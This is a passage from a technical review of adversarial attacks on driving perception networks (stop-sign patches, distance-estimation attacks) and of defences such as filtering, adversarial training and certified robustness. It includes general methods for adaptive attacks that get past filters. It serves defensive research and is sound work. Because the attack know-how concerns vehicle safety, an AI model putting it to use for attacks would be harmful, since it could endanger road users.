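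The first column is seriously suspect, though, because noise lowered mAP50 to 70.49% while Auto-PGD left it at 95.09%. With the same limit on pixel changes, a working Auto-PGD attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM and far more than random noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD had little effect because the detector had only one class to find, but FGSM did much more damage on the same task. The noise may have changed the pixels much more than Auto-PGD did, or Auto-PGD's optimisation may have failed.

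We can't tell which, because the paper gives neither σ for the noise nor the maximum pixel change for the attacks. So the results can show which filter works best against a given set of images, but not whether noise is more dangerous than an optimised attack. The contrast between 0.30 and 34.45 metres in the distance tests has the same weakness.

### The distance to the vehicle ahead

For the distance tests, Chen and colleagues changed only the part of each frame that showed the vehicle ahead. They measured errors against the network's estimate from the clean frame, so the errors don't include mistakes the network makes on clean frames. A positive error means the vehicle seems too far away, which is the dangerous direction. The table lists average errors in metres for noise and for CAP, the digital attack on adaptive cruise control. Its last row is for a network retrained on a mixture of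 attacks.

| Defence | Noise, 0–20 m | CAP, 0–20 m | Noise, 60–80 m | CAP, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 29.62 | 0.14 | 6.83 |
| Median | −0.02 | 25.55 | −1.89 | 1.98 |
| Bit depth | 1.66 | 28.17 | −2.57 | 0.64 |
| Randomisation | 4.51 | 4.73 | −24.18 | −21.38 |
| Diffusion | −1.06 | 8.42 | −5.27 | −4.08 |
| Mixed retraining | 0.25 | 4.89 | −43.04 | 0.79 |

With median blurring, CAP still made a nearby vehicle seem 25.55 metres too far away. Randomisation cut this error to 4.73 metres, but almost all of the remaining error seems to come from randomisation itself. Noise moved the estimate by 0.30 metres without randomisation and by 4.51 metres with it.

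This is apparently because randomisation removed much of the real distance information along with the attack, which moved the estimates towards the middle distances. Under CAP, the average errors with randomisation were 4.73, 0.16, −11.44 and −21.38 metres in the four distance ranges. If the vehicles in each range averaged 10, 30, 50 and 70 metres away, the network's estimates averaged about 15, 30, 39 and 49 metres. A network that output 30 metres for every image would have errors of 20, 0, −20 and −40 metres.

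Median blurring also removes less of the attack at long range than the raw errors suggest. CAP's error at 60 to 80 metres fell from 6.83 to 1.98 metres, but the filter also shifted the noise result by about 2 metres in the opposite direction. Without that shift, roughly 4 metres of the attack's effect remain. This is still a larger proportional reduction than at close range, perhaps because a distant vehicle covers few pixels, so a small window can blur most of the pattern on it.

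All of these are signed averages, in which errors of +10 and −10 metres cancel, so an average near zero doesn't show that the individual estimates were accurate. Large underestimates are a problem too, because they could make a car brake for a vehicle that is still far away.

Diffusion did well against the strongest attacks. Within 20 metres, it reduced the error caused by Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 4.98 metres, and the error caused by CAP to 8.42 metres. But it took 1 to 2 seconds per image, and a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres in that time. The simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds, which is short enough to finish between frames at 20 frames per second. *DBLP* (2025) reports a faster diffusion method that takes 0.2 seconds per image, and says this makes real-time use feasible. At 20 frames per second, that is still a delay of four frames.

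### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image. It looks for network weights θ that minimise the error under the worst allowed change δ:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The inner maximisation builds an attack against the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to resist it. The best attack changes as the network changes, so the full method has to keep building new ones, which adds a lot of computation to training. The method adds no delay when the trained network runs in the car.

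According to *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), adversarial training typically works only against the kinds of attack used in training. To test this, Chen and colleagues retrained YOLOv8 on images from one attack at a time and ran it on images from the others. They also retrained it on a mixture of all four attacks. The table shows recall in per cent.

| Training images | Noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
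|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 63.06 | 61.04 | 89.34 | 83.77 |
| Noise | – | 93.69 | 98.20 | 85.59 |
| FGSM | 98.60 | – | 98.39 | 87.61 |
| Auto-PGD | 98.65 | 87.61 | – | 84.40 |
| RP2 | 54.50 | 60.40 | 87.56 | – |
| Mixture | 96.70 | 95.19 | 97.64 | 88.96 |

Training on any one of noise, FGSM and Auto-PGD helped a lot against the other two, but added less than 4 percentage points of recall against RP2. Training on RP2 didn't help against anything else and made the detector worse under noise. It also lowered precision under FGSM from 89.74% to 67.01%, so about a third of the reported stop signs were false. A patch changes a small area by a large amount, while the other attacks make smaller changes over a wide area, so training against one kind of change seems to help little against the other.

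Recall is more reliable than mAP50 for this comparison because some of the mAP50 values published after retraining are inconsistent with the published precision and recall. Against RP2, the network trained on the mixture reached 97.88% precision at 88.96% recall, which implies an average precision of at least about 87% under the usual calculation, but the paper's table gives 81.95%.

Even the high recall figures may overstate how well retraining works. Each attack's set contained 416 stop-sign images. If these were altered copies of the same 416 photographs, as seems likely from the matching numbers, training a network on one set also exposed it to the photographs in the next. Chen and colleagues also seem to have tested the retrained networks on stored images made to attack the old weights. An attack designed for the retrained weights could be much more effective.

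In the distance tests, the mixture reduced Auto-PGD's error within 20 metres to 5.84 metres, close to diffusion's result but without the delay. But with noise at 60 to 80 metres, the same network's average error was −43.04 metres, so a vehicle 70 metres away would seem to be 27 metres away. Chen and colleagues conclude that training for short distances harmed the network at long ones. That explanation doesn't fit the results for the other attacks, where the error at 60 to 80 metres was under 1.5 metres. The failure may be specific to noise, or the number may be a mistake.

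Chen and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar internal features for altered copies of the same image. It raised mAP50 under noise from 70.49% to about 80%, much less than median blurring did.

### Filters in other driving tests

A small median filter can sometimes stop a large patch. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked MapTR, a network that maps lane and road boundaries from six cameras. Their three attacks were meant to make road boundaries disappear from the map. One changed pixels across the whole image, another placed digital patches of 60×120 pixels at the roadside, and the third, MIRAGE, used an image generator to realistically change features such as shadows and road texture. The table shows the average number of boundaries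 MapTR detected per scene. The average for clean images was 8.14.

| Attack | No filter | JPEG compression | Median | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image changes | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Roadside patches | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

The median filter restored about 87% of the boundaries that the patches had removed. Its window was only 3 pixels wide, too small to erase the patches, so the filter must have disrupted their pattern. The patches probably relied on fine detail, since they never had to work after being printed and photographed. They were also weak, removing fewer than two boundaries per scene.

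MIRAGE resisted all three filters much better. Its changes look like ordinary parts of a street scene, so they contain little fine detail for a median filter to remove. A diffusion model is also less likely to correct them, because it is trained to produce images that look natural. However, the table gives only the number of boundaries, so it doesn't show whether the restored ones are in the right place.

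Restoring enough of the image to drive safely is harder when most of the data is gone. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) describes a CARLA test of a version of the driving agent NEAT in which an attack turned 80% of the camera's pixels black or white at random. The defence was an adaptive median filter, which replaces only pixels with the extreme values 0 or 255 and widens its window from 3×3 up to 7×7 until it finds usable neighbours.

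With the filter on, the car's path still drifted by 30% to 45%, and in one run the car crashed. The study gives no comparable figure without the filter, so it's unclear how much the filter helped. A separate network scored how abnormal each image looked. It gave clean images 0, attacked images 0.39 and filtered images 0.38, so by this measure filtering made almost no difference. The noise in this attack is neither Gaussian nor optimised, and it is extreme, leaving only a fifth of the original pixels.

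An older approach trains a network to clean the image. *DriveGuard* (2021) fed several frames at a time to a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Its tests covered random noise and image artefacts but not optimised attacks, so they are better evidence of how it handles faulty cameras than of how it handles attackers.

Adding noise can work better against patches than removing detail. *Securing the Lane* (2025) tested defences on four lane-detection networks in the MetaDrive simulator. Gaussian noise and adversarial training significantly reduced the attacks' success without lowering accuracy, while Gaussian blur did poorly. This may be because blur weakens thin lane markings as well as the patch, leaves broad shapes in place, and does the same thing to every frame.

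*Highway Hijackers* (Blazevic, Toch and Basic, 2024), an earlier study from Graz University of Technology, attacked the same four networks. It counted an attack as successful if the car left the road or if the software mostly lost track of the lanes over the last 20 simulation steps. The simulated car braked when no lanes were visible. An attack success rate defined this way would include both cars that drove off the road and cars that stopped in their lane, so a lower rate wouldn't show which danger a defence had reduced.

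### Finding the patch and removing it

A more targeted defence looks for the patch and then covers or smooths only that area, so the rest of the image stays sharp. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 patch defences, two of which have mathematical guarantees. They attacked 11 detectors with patches that hide people and measured average precision for the class "person", using the same overlap rule as mAP50.

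Without a defence, average precision was 30.74%. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.53% by looking for areas that differ statistically from normal images. PAD reached 76.12% but took about 30 seconds per image. LGS smooths areas with unusually rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, on the assumption that patches contain such changes. It averaged 71.58%, but reached only 29.55% in its worst case.

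NAPGuard located patches more accurately than the other defences, but it did not protect the detector best overall. Even a defence that outlines a patch perfectly can leave a hole in the image where the person's body was, and a rough outline may be enough to stop the attack. Some defences also mark clean parts of the image as patches, which can remove real information.

Zheng and colleagues then printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from 3, 6 and 9 metres away. With the defences in place, average precision was 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch than at other angles. A car usually approaches a road sign or the back of another vehicle from about this direction. The distances tested were also much shorter than the roughly 20 metres a car needs to stop from 35 mph.

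### Flagging frames instead of repairing them

Software that can't repair an image may still be able to warn the rest of the car. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built a small network that compares overlapping views from three cameras at two consecutive moments and labels the newer images as normal or as one of three attacks. The attacks, none of which was a printed patch, were blur from sound waves that shake the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that create ghost objects.

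On a simulated route of 1,130 metres, a continuous blur attack lowered the score of the driving agent Transfuser from 100 to 0.13. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Strong electromagnetic interference did not always do less harm when it was less frequent. It stopped Transfuser almost immediately when applied to every frame, had no effect on the score when applied to every fourth frame, and lowered the score to 21.6 when applied to every eleventh frame. A single route is too small a test to explain these differences.

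The detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. But it was trained on all three attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones. Two methods trained only on normal images did much worse. They detected every blurred image but none of the ghost-object attacks, and they wrongly labelled about three quarters of the other images as electromagnetic interference.

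A perfect score also doesn't rule out frequent false alarms on a real drive. The test included 1,780 normal samples. If these were independent, zero errors would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second. The image-scoring network in the CARLA noise study had a false-alarm rate of under 5%. If that applies to each frame, there could be up to one false alarm every 2 seconds at 10 frames per second.

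To prevent a crash, a warning has to trigger a response, such as switching to a backup controller that stops the car. Sahu and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work, so their results show that software can recognise these attacks but not whether it can prevent the crashes.

### An attacker who knows the filter

An adaptive attacker optimises the patch with the filter, g, already in place:

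p* = argmax over p of E[L(f(g(x′)), y)]

This search favours lines at least two pixels wide when the defence is a median filter. If the defence resizes images randomly, the average E also includes the random sizes, much as stop-sign attacks already average over distances.

Attackers can get around bit-depth reduction, although it looks harder because rounding usually erases a tiny change to a pixel, leaving no gradient to follow. The network is still vulnerable to larger changes, which the attacker can find by rounding the image when calculating the output and ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient. Bouzidi and colleagues' attack on planners used a similar method.

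Many published defences failed in this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 more defences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. Testing with a weak adaptive attack can overstate a defence's safety as much as testing with none.

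Attacking a diffusion filter takes more computation because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps, but it is feasible. To create MIRAGE's images, Wang, Song and colleagues calculated gradients through several denoising steps and the mapping network together. They did this to make the changes look realistic, but an attacker could use the same kind of calculation against a diffusion filter.

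Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing patch defences. Defences did relatively better if they used complex or random models, or if they relied on properties that all patches share. Randomness helps because the attacker can't know exactly how the defence will change the next frame. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes BaRT, a random defence that applies a barrage of image changes to resist adaptive attacks. In a car, those changes could cause the kind of distance errors that randomisation caused in OpenPilot.

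Tests on driving software fall short of this standard. Chen and colleagues describe no adaptive attack, and the CARLA noise study largely did not explore attacks that target a network's specific weaknesses. Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about their detector. They argue that an adaptive version of their attacks would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background interference makes difficult.

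That argument is reasonable for sound waves but much weaker for patches, because a patch attacker can do the extra optimisation on a computer and print the result. The attacker does need to know or guess which filter the car uses, and a secret or random filter makes this harder. But some patches survive filtering without the extra optimisation. Median blurring barely reduced RP2's effect in Chen and colleagues' tests, and there is no sign in the paper that they designed the patches to survive it.

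## Can robustness be guaranteed rather than measured?

Researchers can guarantee robustness, but only against attacks within limits they set in advance. Unlike the filters in the last section, such a guarantee, or certificate, holds against every attack within its limits, even if the attacker knows the defence. Existing certificates mostly cover either very small changes spread over the image or a single small patch, and many attacks on road signs are larger. Certification methods also run the network dozens or thousands of times per image.

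### Gaussian noise as a defence

Randomised smoothing uses Gaussian noise, which is usually a weak attack, to protect a classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier f. They make many copies of an image, add fresh noise to each, classify them all and return the most common label:

g(x) = argmax over c of P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

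Suppose f labels a share pA of the noisy copies "stop sign" and a share pB with the runner-up label. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common label stays the same for any change to the image with a total length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The total length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

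The proof works because an attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a move that is short compared with σ leaves most of the cloud where it was. With only two labels, the share of "stop sign" labels after a change δ is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A change of length 0.25 can lower this share from 99% to 91%, and a change of length 0.5 can lower it to 63%. A change of length 0.58 can lower it to 50%, at which point "stop sign" may lose its majority.

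With two labels, Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance from an image to a linear classifier's nearest error also gives R. For an ordinary neural network, the formula only approximates the distance to the nearest error, but for a smoothed classifier it gives a guaranteed minimum, whatever network f is.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3.0. The larger radius required more noise, which lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 67% to 44%.

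Certification also takes a lot of computation, because the software can only estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds per image and left up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Classifying an image without certifying it used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, or three frames at 20 frames per second. But even if all 100 copies agreed, the same statistical method would certify a radius of at most 0.38 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.95 for 100,000 copies.

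### Why this doesn't cover patches

If a patch changes 50×50 colour pixels (7,500 values) by 0.5 each, the change has a length of about 43, which is about 75 times the radius of 0.58. A radius of 43 with the same shares would require a σ of almost 19. Since the range from black to white is 1, that much noise would completely hide the sign.

A higher-resolution camera wouldn't close this gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution image stays recognisable under stronger noise, so σ can be larger. If the image has twice as many pixels in each direction, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the image can tolerate about twice the σ. But the same patch then contains four times as many values, which also doubles its L2 length.

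A patch outside the radius R may still fail to fool the smoothed classifier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will fail. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change longer than R, there is a possible classifier with the same shares pA and pB whose smoothed answer would change. Proving a larger radius would therefore require more information than those two shares.

### What a certified box guarantees

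Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take the median of each box coordinate across noisy copies of an image. A majority vote doesn't suit coordinates because they are numbers, and one bad result can distort a mean. If five copies put the left edge of a box at pixels 99, 100, 100, 101 and 600, the median is 100 but the mean is 200.

For any attack with a total length below b, the median stays between two percentiles of the results for noisy copies of the clean image:

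Φ(−b/σ) and Φ(b/σ)

Chiang and colleagues used b = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles are at pixels 97 and 104 for the left edge of a stop sign's box, an attack of size 0.36 can't move the median edge outside that range.

A box is certified as correct only if its label can't change and every position within the bounds passes the overlap rule used for mAP50. That rule is loose for driving. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and still pass. A box of the right width can pass with just over half the right height, and software that estimated distance from the height would place the vehicle almost twice as far away. The certificate also doesn't cover patches that change the image by more than 0.36 in total, and practically every printed patch exceeds that limit.

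Few boxes met even this standard. Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision on everyday photographs from 48.66% to 31.93%, and the certified average precision was only 4.21%. Without a network that removed noise before detection, the smoothed detector's average precision fell below 10%. Each image also needed 2,000 noisy copies. A detector that takes a twentieth of a second per image would need 100 seconds to process them one after another.

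The smoothed detector may be more robust in practice than the 4.21% figure indicates. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it directly, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they conclude that their bound is probably loose. But they used only 20 attack steps, each estimated from five noisy samples, so a stronger attack might do more damage.

### Masking a patch without knowing where it is

A certificate for patches has to assume a limit on the area an attacker can change rather than on the amount of change. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) mainly consider one square patch that can have any content and appear anywhere in the image. They assume that the attacker may know everything about the defence and that the defender needs to know only the patch's maximum size.

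PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a square mask, which it moves s pixels at a time. For a patch p pixels wide, the mask has to be p + s − 1 pixels wide so that at least one position covers the whole patch. For example, a 128×128 image with a 20-pixel patch and steps of 19 pixels needs a 38-pixel mask in 36 positions.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

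1. It classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask.
3. If all the two-mask versions of a copy keep that copy's label, it returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

If only one mask covers the whole patch, the vote might be 35 to 1 for "speed limit". But the copy labelled "stop sign" contains none of the patch, so a second mask doesn't change its label, and PatchCleanser returns "stop sign" despite the vote. An attacker could also design the patch to produce a third label, such as "yield", under one of the other masks. One of the second masks will cover the patch and restore "stop sign", so PatchCleanser rejects "yield".

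The researchers certify an image by checking that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, no patch within the limit can change the result. A wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round or pass the second, because one mask always covers the patch and restores the correct label. A wrong majority label can't be chosen by default either, because the correct label would already have passed the second round.

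On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of test images and correctly labelled 83.9% of clean ones. The best earlier certified defences reached about 55% on clean images. Xiang and colleagues stress that certification needs the true label, so these figures estimate overall robustness but don't guarantee the answer for any particular image on the road.

A car could use the classifier's own answer in place of the true label, but *MRCert* (2026) points out that existing masking methods can't certify an image that already contains a patch. If the patch fools the classifier, the classifier gives different labels when a mask covers the patch and when it doesn't, so the check fails.

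### Why traffic signs are harder

A mask large enough to cover a patch can also cover the small symbol in the middle of a traffic sign, which often determines the sign's meaning. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured this effect on 2,000 images of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A small network they trained from scratch had an error rate of about 3% with masks near the border, but 50% to 59% with the four masks over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit images passed certification.

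They then trained the network on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing central masks more often. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50, the larger of their two networks.

| Test | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Clean images, PatchCleanser | 96.1 | 93.7 |
| Certified against any patch within the limit | 4.8 | 60.0 |
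| Actual patches, no defence | 76.6 | 80.7 |
| Actual patches, PatchCleanser | 74.6 | 85.7 |

PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy under actual patches with normal training but helped with the new training, although clean accuracy was then 5.5 percentage points below that of the normal, undefended network. Saxena and colleagues designed their patches against the undefended network, so a patch designed against the defence might lower accuracy below 85.7%, but not below 60.0% on the same images, because the certificate also covers such adaptive attacks.

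The 60% also may not include any speed-limit images, because the remaining 40% is 800 images, more than all the speed-limit images in the test. The paper gives no separate figure for speed-limit images after the new training. If a patch or mask hides all the digits, no defence can tell a limit of 30 from one of 80 by looking at the sign.

With a certified accuracy of 60%, a car could still misread fewer than four signs in ten, because an uncertified image may get the right label and a tracker needs only a few correct frames in a row to register a sign. But the frames of one sign look alike, so a car could approach a sign without a single frame being certified. Saxena and colleagues tested separate images, so we can't tell from their results how often that would happen.

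### Masking half the image

PatchCleanser returns one label per image, but a detector has to find several objects at once. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by dividing the image with k vertical and k horizontal lines. For each line, it runs the detector twice, covering a different side of the image each time. If a patch covers the right side of a car, covering everything to the right of a vertical line just left of the patch hides the patch and leaves most of the car visible. ObjectSeeker can use the same lines for patches of any size or shape, though certification still assumes a particular size.

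The detector may find the same car many times, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicates without letting the attacker delete a correct box. It discards a box from a half-image only if a full-image box with the same label covers more than a fraction τ of it. It then groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one box.

Suppose a box from a half-image lies completely within a car and covers 60% of it. If τ is 0.8, any full-image box that replaces it must cover at least 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, of the car. The attacker therefore can't make the car disappear from the output.

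This guarantee covers only hiding attacks, so a patch could still create a false object. It requires a box with the correct label over part of the object, but doesn't limit how far the box extends beyond it. A box over the entire frame would satisfy it, but the planner couldn't use that box to locate the car.

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on three datasets, including the driving dataset KITTI. It lowered performance on clean images by only about 1%, and certified 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than DetectorGuard, the only earlier certified defence against hiding patches. But DetectorGuard was a weak baseline, certifying about 30% of objects on one dataset and 10% on another when the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. A patch on the sign or vehicle is harder to defend against because it also covers part of the object.

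### Speed and newer methods

PatchCleanser usually stops after one round on a clean image, which takes 36 network runs in the traffic-sign setup. A patch can trigger the second round, and testing all pairs of masks takes 666 runs. At 20 frames per second, each run could take at most 1.4 milliseconds if only the first round is needed, or 0.08 milliseconds if all 666 runs are needed. Processing the masked copies in parallel would help, but Saxena and colleagues report no frame rate. Using fewer masks is faster, but each mask must be larger and hides more of the sign.

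ObjectSeeker needs 4k + 1 detector runs, so ten lines in each direction would take 41 runs per frame, or 820 per second.

*CertMask* (2025) reduces computation by using only one round of masking, and reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch, compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that can give an image several labels, which suits street scenes better than a single label but still doesn't provide bounding boxes. Neither result shows a certified defence processing images as fast as a car's cameras produce them.

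### Real patches are often too large

The certificates for traffic signs assume a much smaller patch than most of the attacks described earlier used. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide filled the image, a patch covering 2.4% of the image would be a square about 12 centimetres wide. Eykholt and colleagues' poster covered the whole sign, and Zhao and colleagues' stickers covered 20% to 25% of it. Zheng and colleagues list the fixed size and number of patches as a major limitation of certified defences.

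PatchCleanser can handle rectangles or several patches, but it needs more or larger masks, which makes the images harder to classify. A thin ring around the sign, as in Ji and colleagues' attack, is especially hard to mask because a square large enough to cover the ring also covers the sign. ObjectSeeker doesn't help either, because any straight line through the sign also crosses the ring.

### From a certified image to a stable car

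These certificates apply to labels and boxes, not to the car's behaviour. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extends a certificate to the steering controller. Its network estimates from a camera image how well the tyres will grip, rather than looking for signs or obstacles, and the software uses this estimate to choose a safe speed and controller settings. If an attacker made snow look like dry road, the car could go too fast and lose control.

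One version of their system classifies the weather or road surface and looks up a range of grip values for it. It uses randomised smoothing but allows cautious mistakes, such as labelling an image of heavy rain "snow" rather than "sunny". The certified radius therefore depends on the most likely unsafe label instead of the second most likely label overall.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 70% of the noisy copies "heavy rain", 28% "snow" and 2% "sunny". Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 0.14 for keeping the label "heavy rain" and 0.32 for avoiding the label "sunny".

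The other version predicts grip as a number and uses median smoothing to get a range of possible values. The controller has to keep the car stable for every value in that range. Designing for a stronger attack widens the range and lowers the safe speed, if necessary to zero. This proof also assumes that the smoothed prediction for the clean image differs from the true grip by no more than a known amount.

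Yang and colleagues used 12,000 images from CARLA, 1,200 from the road-surface dataset RTK and 6,000 real driving images from RobotCar. The table shows their instability score under an attack meant to make the car go too fast. Zero is the best score, and both unsmoothed versions scored zero without an attack. For the smoothed classifier, the table shows the score at the best of three noise levels.

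| Dataset | Classifier | Smoothed classifier | Grip prediction | Smoothed grip prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 200 | 6.36 | 200 | 0 |
| RTK | 37.5 | 18.99 | 200 | 0 |
| RobotCar | 61.5 | 6.82 | 200 | 0 |

These scores were measured under one common attack and are neither certified limits nor crash rates. The paper doesn't explain their scale. The smoothed classifier's scores above zero suggest that some attacks fell outside its certificate. Yang and colleagues give the attack's size as 255 without units. If that is a total length on the 0-to-255 scale, it equals 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale. Some of the certified radii, which range from roughly 0.6 to 2.3, are smaller than that.

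The guarantee assumes that the attacker changes the image by no more than a fixed total amount. A printed patch would easily exceed the limits used in these tests. Even within the limit, the guarantee covers only the car's ability to follow its lane at a speed that suits the road, so a car could meet that standard and still drive through a stop sign that its detector missed.

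## Does a second sensor, or memory of earlier frames, expose the error?

A second sensor can expose many camera errors if the software compares the two sensors' results before merging them. Many camera-LiDAR networks merge the data first, and in several tests a printed pattern kept these networks from detecting people and vehicles even though the LiDAR data was clean. Memory of earlier frames catches sudden errors but can miss slow or constant ones.

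### Comparing each reading with earlier ones

The Kalman filter in a tracker can also reject suspicious readings. It takes its last estimate of the distance, d, and the speed v at which the gap is closing, and predicts the distance one frame later:

d̂ = d − vΔt

It then accepts the new measurement z only if

|z − d̂| ≤ 3s, with s = √(P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement error, so s is the typical difference between the prediction and the measurement when nothing is wrong. If predictions are usually off by 0.9 metres and measurements by 1.2 metres, s is 1.5 metres.

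If the filter predicts 40 metres and the camera measures 58, the difference of 18 metres is 12 times s, so the filter rejects the reading and keeps its prediction. If ordinary errors follow the bell curve, this rule rejects only about one good reading in 370, and the prediction can easily replace a single missing reading.

An error that grows by 0.3 metres per frame can pass the filter's check. Each accepted reading pulls the estimate towards the false distance, so the next prediction starts from a value that is already wrong. If the filter corrects its estimate by 30% of the difference between the reading and the prediction, that difference settles at 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1 metre, well below the 4.5-metre limit. After 60 frames, or 3 seconds, the reading is 18 metres too long and the filter's estimate is only 0.7 metres behind it.

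CAP, the digital attack on cruise control, behaves roughly like this. In the OpenPilot tests, its error was on average about 23 metres larger at close range than at 60 to 80 metres. If a car closes the gap from 70 to 10 metres at 10 metres per second, the error grows by an average of about 0.19 metres per frame. However, it may jump enough in some frames for the filter to reject them.

A slow drift also looks like a change in speed. At 20 frames per second, a drift of 0.3 metres per frame is 6 metres per second, so a car closing at 10 metres per second would seem to be closing at only 4. Radar could expose this because it measures closing speed directly.

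The rule can also reject correct readings. If another car cuts in at 20 metres when the filter predicts 40, the true reading looks like an attack. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the filter relies on its prediction, the real gap is 3 metres shorter than predicted after one second and 12 metres shorter after two. The software therefore can't reject readings for long, but a printed patch can stay in view for many seconds.

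Some neural networks have built-in memory. BEVDet4D, for example, combines features from the current and previous frames into a bird's-eye view of the scene. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) tested it in CARLA in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a report for a research centre led by Clemson University. The network scored 0.15 mAP for cars and 0.08 for pedestrians when the patch appeared only in the latest frame, and 0.00 for both when it appeared in every frame.

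The version without memory scored 0.22 and 0.14 with no patch, and 0.00 for both with a patch. One clean earlier frame therefore preserved much of the accuracy, but a patch stuck to a vehicle leaves no clean frames.

### What LiDAR, radar and maps can add

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that stickers and posters change an object's colour but not its shape, so they barely affect LiDAR. If a pattern on a T-shirt hides a pedestrian from the camera, LiDAR pulses still bounce off her body. If a pattern on a lorry makes the camera estimate its distance as 54 metres instead of 20, the LiDAR reading should still be 20. But software that averaged the two readings would get 37 metres, which is still far too long.

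The rule for combining detections matters just as much. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR make independent errors, and each misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a nonexistent pedestrian in 1% of scenes.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | Missed if a patch defeats the camera | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.25% | 5% | 2% |
| Both sensors must agree | 9.75% | 100% | 0.01% |

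Requiring agreement would be the worst choice against a hiding attack, although it is the better one against false objects.

LiDAR also gets fewer points from distant objects. If it takes a reading every 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a pedestrian 20 metres away returns nearly 90 points, but one 50 metres away returns about 14. A LiDAR detector could miss the more distant pedestrian even without an attack.

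Comparing sensors helps much less with the meaning of a sign. LiDAR can detect a flat plate on a pole, and perhaps that it has eight sides, but speed limit signs for 30 and 80 have the same shape. Radar has the same problem.

A map can supply some of the missing information. If the map lists a stop sign at the next junction and the camera doesn't find it, the car can slow down as if the sign were there. A map is less useful for exposing a false sign, because a sign that isn't on the map could be a temporary limit that road workers put up that morning. The car also has to know its position well enough to tell a motorway from the slower road beside it.

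### A second camera is not an independent sensor

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its sideways shift in pixels. The distance is

Z = fB ÷ shift

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a vehicle 15 metres away has a shift of 20 pixels.

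If the vehicle has vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image with the neighbouring stripe in the other. The measured shift then becomes 25 pixels, which gives a distance of 12 metres, or 15 pixels, which gives 20 metres.

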